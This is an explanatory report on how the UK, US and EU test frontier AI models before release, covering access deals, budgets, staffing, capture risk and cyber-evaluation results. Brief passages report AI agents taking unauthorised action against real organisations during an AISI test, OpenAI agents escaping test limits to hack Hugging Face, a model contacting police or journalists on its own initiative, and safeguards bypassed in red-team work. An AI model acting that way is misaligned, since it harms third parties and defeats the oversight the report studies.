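# How governments work with frontier AI developers on safety, and the public capacity they lack

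## What a government needs from AI developers, and what it can lack

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places them at the top of a wider class called foundation models, which take very large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many uses. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models.

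Several governments want to know, before a company releases a frontier AI model, whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards against such uses work. Until release, the developer's own staff are usually the only people who have studied the model. They know what data went into it, which tests they ran, which results worried them and which tests they skipped. Officials have to make decisions about the model while knowing much less about it than the developer does, a problem economists call information asymmetry. Release doesn't fully close the gap. Bommasani and colleagues describe continuing "information deficits" about where companies get their data, how they handle safety and security, how they test before release and what happens once people use the models.

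### What a test can show

The main tool for narrowing the gap is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. In spring 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does such evaluations, tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking. AISI had built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

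The model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once somebody has let it in. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could beat a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

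Failures are also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial systems. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, which the institute received later, solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who had taken the earlier failure as the model's limit would have been wrong. A test like this shows only that a particular version can do at least this much under particular conditions.

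### A public problem in private hands

Egan, Michaels and Withers called AI risk "a public problem in private hands" in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The government has the duty to protect national security, but a few companies have most of the technical expertise.

Part of their evidence is the gap in resources between government and industry. The United States houses 74.4% of the world's AI computing power, and the private sector owns almost 94% of that. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, at least five thousand times the $10–20 million that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), received in fiscal year 2025. The best-paid job under the AI evaluation budget of CAISI's parent agency paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was advertising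 a post on its own evaluation team at $200,000–370,000 plus equity. People who can design a hard test for a frontier model can usually also help train a better one, so the government has to compete for them with the companies it wants to examine.

These numbers need careful reading, because owning the machines is different from understanding the models, and the pay comparison uses only one agency's budget line and one company's job advertisement. The evidence about information is more telling. In late 2025, developers shared information with the federal government only by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave early access to their main models. Google's and xAI's latest model documentation did not mention sharing anything with the government. One developer's lawyers reportedly advised it against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear assessments, because the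 results might bring liability or regulation.

Disclosing problems can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompts encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious wrongdoing by a user. Critics attacked Anthropic for it, though later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models. The company that looks hardest for problems can therefore seem to sell the most dangerous product, and Egan and colleagues expect such incentives to make developers share less over time.

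Some of this changed in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Governments and developers cooperate voluntarily because each has something the other needs. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that no AI company has. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, to assess nuclear risks from its models.

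### The five parts of public capacity

Public capacity is what a public body needs in order to judge and act for itself. It has five parts: access to the models, expertise, money and computing power, authority, and independence. Each is a poor substitute for the others, so a body with four of them can still fail because it lacks the fifth. A capacity gap is the difference between the job a government gives a body and what that body has the capacity to do. Real institutions rarely lack exactly one part, so the cases here are those where the lack of one part did, or could do, most of the damage.

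Access is the easiest lack to see, and money and skilled staff don't guarantee it. AISI has funding and staff who have tested frontier models for years. But in September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that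 a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The European Union has the opposite problem. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, can demand documents and access to models, run evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission's own figure is slightly higher, at over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much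 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. Headcount is a crude measure of expertise, since five outstanding researchers may find more than fifty average ones, but this is a small team to supervise every frontier developer selling in Europe.

Evaluators need money for computing power as well as salaries. AISI measures the computing power used in a test in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In its network simulations, it let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The models got further as the budget grew, and AISI expects that they would have gone further still with more. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable from year to year, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. AISI chose that cap, but an evaluator that could afford no more would underestimate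 the models by an amount it couldn't measure, even if it had the right model, good staff and full legal powers.

A government body may lack the authority to make companies share information, as the US Cyber Safety Review Board did. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021 to bring officials and company experts together to investigate major hacks. In April 2024 it blamed Microsoft's "inadequate" security culture for a breach that let Chinese hackers read US government email. It then turned to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telecommunications networks. Companies became reluctant to share information, and as Egan and colleagues point out, the board had no subpoena power, so it could not legally force them to. Its part-time membership and limited resources were also weaknesses. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025.

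A government body also needs the authority to act on its findings, or access to someone who has that authority. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that, after two years of AISI testing, the safeguards on every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The same announcement said that AISI's findings were not meant as policy recommendations.

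Independence means distance from the companies and from politicians who would prefer a particular answer. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading part in setting a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and the final decision on which models cross it. Under the order, the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before their first release to selected partners. The NSA has ample money and hacking expertise, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch the agency's errors, so nobody can tell a sound decision from a mistaken or convenient one.

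A personnel case from the same year is harder to interpret. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to run CAISI, but lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. The known facts are consistent with the government either guarding a testing center against industry influence or punishing a company through a technical appointment.

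### Forms of coordination

Governments try to get what they lack in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily a company can say no.

In an advisory exchange, officials and companies share information or advice in a board, council or forum, without binding commitments on either side. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA rehearsed an AI security incident with the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and used the lessons in guidance published the following January. Officials learn from such meetings whom to call and how the companies think, but they do not get to examine a model.

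A voluntary access agreement is a non-binding arrangement under which a developer allows a government body to test its models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and its newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Testers need these because refusals show how well a model refuses but very little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The weakness of these agreements is that the developer can withdraw access at any time.

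A legal duty to disclose takes that option away, at least for what the law covers. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The EU's AI Office can also run its own evaluations and demand changes, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. These powers matter because a company can meet a duty to publish with a document that nobody in government can check.

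Delegation means that a regulator lets a company's own staff carry out official safety checks, as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft makers. It solves the regulator's shortage of expertise by relying on the industry's, but it makes the checks less independent. The safety frameworks that leading AI developers have written for themselves differ from delegation because those companies check their own work without official appointment and can change the rules when they want.

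A third-party evaluator is an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government. One example is METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a software task AI models can complete. The credibility of an evaluation depends largely on who pays for it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, because their contracts restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on developers' money. These centers would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Bommasani and colleagues also want legal protections, called safe harbors, for outside evaluators.

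### Why closeness is a risk

All of these arrangements, except perhaps a bare duty to publish, put officials in regular contact with companies. That contact creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials who learn about a technology mainly from the companies that sell it, and who may hope to work for one of them later, can come to see its problems as the companies do.

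Avoiding industry is a poor defence against its influence, though. Officials and companies both learn from working together. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that joint work with CAISI and AISI had exposed weaknesses in the safeguards that stop users from persuading a model to break its rules. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), which deals mostly with governments as users of AI, argues that a government without experienced staff becomes more vulnerable to private influence because it cannot oversee its partners or assess alternatives to what they offer.

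The risk of capture is greatest where access is voluntary. Egan and colleagues write that CAISI's success depends on positive and collaborative relationships with developers. This is sensible advice, but capture could begin in those relationships, because a testing center that needs access to the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. That motive is far from proof that CAISI or AISI has ever softened a finding. A government would like to have what the sociologist Peter Evans named embedded autonomy, in which the state stays close to business and can still refuse its demands.

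To judge any of these arrangements, it helps to ask what the state learns, from whom, whether it can check the information, and whether it can act on it. In its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI learned that the model could take over a small, undefended network. The finding came from AISI's own experiment, on a version that Anthropic had chosen to supply. AISI could check the result because it had built the network and run the attempts itself. Acting on it was harder, because a voluntary agreement gave AISI no power to make Anthropic change anything. AISI instead advised organisations to install their security updates and control who has access to their systems.

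## United Kingdom: a state testing institute that relies on voluntary access

AISI is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard, but no British law requires developers to let it test their models. Its access depends on their agreement and, as the events of September 2026 showed, on what the White House asks of them.

### From a Downing Street meeting to an institute

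In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalls them saying that AI was improving at a pace that surprised even them, with serious consequences for jobs and national security, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which replaced the taskforce, with Hogarth as chair. The companies that AISI examines therefore helped persuade the government that it was needed, which is an odd origin for an examiner, though their leaders also knew most about what was coming.

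By the end of 2024 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the renamed institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

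In the same announcement, the department reported an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, while the department's own institute was looking for dangers in Anthropic's models. Ministers saw no conflict in this. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called AISI's work "rooted in the strength of our partnerships with the companies".

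### Money, people and machines

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year. Reports of the government's 2025 spending plans gave a figure of £240 million, which is a little over three and a half years of funding at that rate. The larger figure is therefore probably the same budget totalled over several years rather than additional funding.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't say what period the money covers. It would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or almost triple it if spent in one. The government has also advertised a £500 million package from the same Budget, but that covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as model testing.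 Even without the new money, AISI has about eight times the annual budget of the US testing centre, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies. It says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government". Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete had taken over as director by September. AISI can offer such people the chance to examine unreleased models from several competing companies, which no company can offer.

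People also move from government to the companies. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made many decisions affecting the AI sector. In 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and still chaired ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

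Neither Sunak nor Clifford works at AISI, and AISI has published findings that no developer would want to publicise, including that it got round the safeguards of every system it tested. The risk is greater among the ministers and advisers who decide how to act on such findings, because some of them may later want jobs at those companies.

AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. These are less useful for testing than one might expect from their value, because a developer that keeps its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret normally runs the model on machines it chooses. Public supercomputers help AISI most with its own research and with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

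### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's work on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how an evaluation proceeds.

Under AISI's voluntary agreements, the developer decides each time whether and when to give AISI a model. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026.

AISI also needs a test that the model might fail. It spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", which simulates the computer network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, this was the hardest cyberattack test AISI had yet designed.

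Then AISI runs the model under conditions that favour the attacker. In Zero Energy, the OpenAI models ran without the usual safeguards against helping with attacks and faced no human defenders. Both solved the test the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours without human help. For the first time, AISI also saw models carry out original security research on their own. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", but as with Mythos Preview, that minimum applies only to attacks on an undefended network.

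Testing of this kind can itself do harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI had been running a hacking challenge on several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later, but the agents had already acted by the time it noticed. A public evaluator therefore needs good security staff as well as good scientists, particularly if it plans to test models that are better at hacking than earlier ones.

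After the test, AISI can share its results with the developer. AISI describes its collaborations as a way to support companies' "safety-related decisions", and joint work in 2025 exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. A developer can repair a weak safeguard, but a dangerous skill is harder to deal with because the skill that lets a model break into a network also makes it useful for defending one. The developer can limit who gets the model, as Anthropic did when it gave the first Mythos model only to selected users. AISI cannot require developers to do this, and The Straits Times mentions no change that OpenAI made because of Zero Energy.

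Publication is the last step, and it can come well after a model's release. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI may well have shared them with OpenAI and ministers much sooner, but a hospital or bank deciding in September how to prepare for the model could not have used them.

Ministers can act quickly on AISI's findings. In an April 2026 open letter to business leaders, they cited its finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model (Wiggin, *cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*). The letter set out steps companies should take to protect themselves.

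### What a cheap test misses

In July 2026 AISI warned developers and policymakers that they risk underestimating models if they rely on low-budget tests. It said that readers of a cyber result should consider the computing budget behind it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI said underestimates could distort decisions about a model's risks, its economic value and whether to release it.

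A model attacks a network by trying something, reading the result and trying again, and each step uses tokens. AISI counts an attempt that reaches its token limit as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with twice as many. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could let the model continue past that limit.

At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts by one model on one simulated network can take a billion tokens. The results of AISI's network simulations support the conclusion that good tests are expensive, though an institute that wants a bigger budget has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

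Tests also take staff time to build. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Zero Energy took five months to build. At that rate, by the time such a test is ready, models can handle tasks at least twice as long as when work on it began. Once a model has solved the test, AISI needs a harder one to tell whether the next model is better. More money would let AISI build several tests at once, but it wouldn't make each one much quicker to build.

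### The White House steps in

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic let American bodies test before launching it for approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

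The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the House of Commons with Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help solve them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office pointed instead to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested the week before.

Members of Parliament were also having trouble getting access to AISI. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The complaint, which he copied to the AI minister, concerned an inquiry into AI and the workforce. But to judge whether voluntary access works, Parliament needs to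 hear from the people who know what companies have refused.

De Zoete did discuss access in a letter to Byrne that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. AISI remained "in daily conversation" with the company and kept its long-standing testing arrangements. It was reassuring that Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but the company had also made no exception for it despite three years of cooperation.

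On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for American authorities to test these models before AISI did. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

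That explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished testing the model. OpenAI declined to comment on the request and Anthropic did not immediately respond, so it is unclear how far the companies complied and how long AISI had to wait.

The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. In October, Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models. After speaking of Britain's long-standing relationship with the United States, he said he was "very confident" that the testing would continue "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". But the only model he named was Google's, and the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Zero Energy results are better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating, because ordinary customers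 cannot get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. There is no similar public evidence for Anthropic's September models.

### What AISI told the prime minister

On 30 November the government published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before. In it, de Zoete and the research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that no known method ensures that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on substantially more capable systems.

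The institute's main concern was AI that does AI research. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February, according to the summary by Inc. Russia, a business magazine. At OpenAI the average researcher directed AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely on its own, but the institute saw a danger in partial automation too. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check them, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

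AISI concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, might slow progress.

Many of the figures come from the companies' internal estimates. AISI can measure whether a model can take over a simulated network, but it has to trust Anthropic's account of who does the company's work. This dependence is a more serious limit on pre-deployment evaluation than a missed model. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some. A government that waits for a product launch could learn about the most important systems late or not at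 all.

AISI's remedy was to draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk. Burnham promised to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. But he only asked the companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

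On 30 November, two days after a call with Burnham, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Britain could not have ordered the delay, and it is not known whether the call influenced the decision.

### Would a legal right to test models help?

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) said the government had introduced no such bill more than a year after the election, and proposed making AISI the regulator. In November 2026 the government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. As Downing Street describes it, the bill gives AISI no right to test models.

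The case for a law has become stronger since 2024. The blogger oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the original promise was based on hypothetical future capabilities, whereas Mythos has since found thousands of unknown security flaws. After OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Onwurah asked the government in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because companies are unlikely to volunteer it.

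The case for voluntary access is that trust gets AISI more than a law could. A law can require a company to hand over a model and specified documents by a deadline, but it would be much harder to require an engineer to mention a worrying result early or help AISI get the best performance out of a model. AISI says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. If AISI could also impose fines, company lawyers would want to check what engineers told it. This is a real drawback, but Britain could reduce it by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to do the science. Companies would then know that refusing AISI might bring a formal demand from the regulator.

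The trust argument also doesn't explain what happened in September. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic had fallen out with AISI. The White House asked them to wait, and a voluntary agreement gave them no reason to refuse.

A law might have done better for some models but not for others. If Parliament had made testing by AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not supplying it to anyone in Britain. The law would have been more likely to help with Claude Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models. To sell them in Britain, the companies would have had to weigh a British legal duty against an American request. They might have persuaded the White House to let AISI have access, or they might have launched later in Britain, leaving British firms without tools that their competitors already had.

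A binding American order would be harder to overcome. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. If laws conflict, an American company will almost certainly obey the country where most of its staff and machines are. A condition on sales would also miss the models that companies use only internally, which were the ones that worried AISI in November. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, where a British regulator could demand documents or question staff, although its parent company is American.

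A legal right of access would therefore help with models on sale in Britain, but much less with the secret or restricted models that matter most. To get access to those, Britain has to offer something that the companies or the US government want. It can offer AISI's skill at building difficult tests, especially while the American center has so much less money. Tom Ough of the news site UnHerd suggests that Britain could gain leverage by concentrating on open-weight models and building many more data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. That would take years, and it would not give AISI access to the next Anthropic model.

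The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier. So even if every American developer denied it access, AISI could still learn roughly what their models had been able to do several months before. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, closed models would by then be completing tasks about 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as those the open-weight models could complete.

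## United States: the Commerce Department's testing center

The US government has its own testing center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Most leading developers are American, so they have more reason to cooperate with the center than with AISI. By May 2026 five of them had agreed to let it test their models. But the center has very little money, and nobody has to act on what it finds.

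### Three names since 2023

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. In 2024 it made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked with AISI to test a model from each. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

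The new administration seemed likely to shift the center's focus from AI safety to speeding up AI, but the center kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. By then an executive order had directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

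NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" among the center's duties. The center is also the industry's main contact in the government, and it works abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Because the center promotes the industry as well as testing its systems, it has some reason not to embarrass the industry.

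### What the agreements provide

The center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, let it test models before and after public release and do research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

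Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the center convenes. Their help matters because the center is small and the people who know which step in making a weapon is hardest mostly work elsewhere in government.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret information, but the center does not lead that work. NIST describes it as the lead for unclassified evaluations, and the June 2026 executive order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring hacking ability.

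The agreements give the center no power over what happens after it tests a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. NIST speaks of "driving voluntary product improvements", which leaves developers to decide whether to make them. The rest of the government does not have to consult the center either, and the center played only a peripheral part in the 2026 decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

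Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and did not explain why. That made it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies had agreed to.

### How the center tested a Chinese model

The center had conducted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only a handful are public. One of the most detailed is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June.

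CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers it controlled, without needing the company's permission. To check that it had set the model up properly, it repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and reproduced the results. It then compared the model with others on hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

The main hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for up to 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker wants. The table gives some of CAISI's results as percentages.

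| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
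| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The science and mathematics tests barely distinguish these models, because all four score above 90%. PortBench is much more informative. CAISI wrote it and has kept it private, so developers can't have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. Prior exposure to public tests may not explain all of the difference between Z.ai's ranking and this result, because PortBench measures a narrower skill than coding in general.

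CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall on this measure as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI's estimate for Chinese open-weight models was similar.

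CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack with no stated criminal purpose. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals, so even a perfect score on these tests would offer little protection.

The comparison depended on versions of the American models that aren't available to the public, with the companies' outer filters switched off. The models still tended to refuse some requests, as they had learned to do in training, so their scores may be too low. The center therefore needs American companies' cooperation to measure how far behind a Chinese model is with this kind of comparison.

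Two weeks later, the center and AISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. In the simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice, which the best models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

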